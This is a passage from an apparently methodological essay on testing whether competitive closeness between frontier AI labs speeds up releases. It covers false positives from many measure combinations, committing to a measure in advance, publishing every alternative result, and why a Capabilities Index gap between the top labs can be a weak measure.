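Without such a commitment, a researcher can easily find a link by accident. The ECI alone has two vintages, versions with and without OpenAI's Pro models, gaps before and after release, and at least three thresholds, which makes at least 24 combinations. If closeness had no effect and 24 combinations were independent tests, each with a 5 percent chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive would be 71 percent. The real chance is lower because the combinations share most of their data, but it is still well above 5 percent.

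The claim being tested should determine the main measure. A test of Armstrong and colleagues' model with public capabilities needs the gap that labs could see at the time, so it should use scores from before the release, as they were then published. Other claims need a different quantity. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues in which fragmentation shifts a fixed pool of industry resources toward speed. Testing that model requires a measure of how divided the industry is, which the gap between the top two labs does not provide.

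Researchers should then report the result for every reasonable alternative alongside the main one. For the six releases, they would publish the whole table of medians, including the three rows in which the link reverses. Readers could see that the link holds at two ECI thresholds and that one of those results depends on GPT-4. They could also repeat the calculation with a different label for Mythos Preview.

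Neither remedy can make a poor measure valid. A researcher who committed in advance to a 30-day release gap would still have labelled GPT-4 as close to LLaMA-65B. It is also too late to commit in advance for past releases. Anyone now choosing between cutoffs of 2.33 and 3 points can look up which side Mythos Preview falls on, so a real test has to wait for future releases.

Agreement between alternative measures is reassuring only if they have different weaknesses. A researcher could add a dozen variations on the ECI and outnumber Arena and revenue without learning anything new. Versions of the ECI based on public models all leave out unreleased models, such as the one Anthropic was holding back on 7 April 2026.
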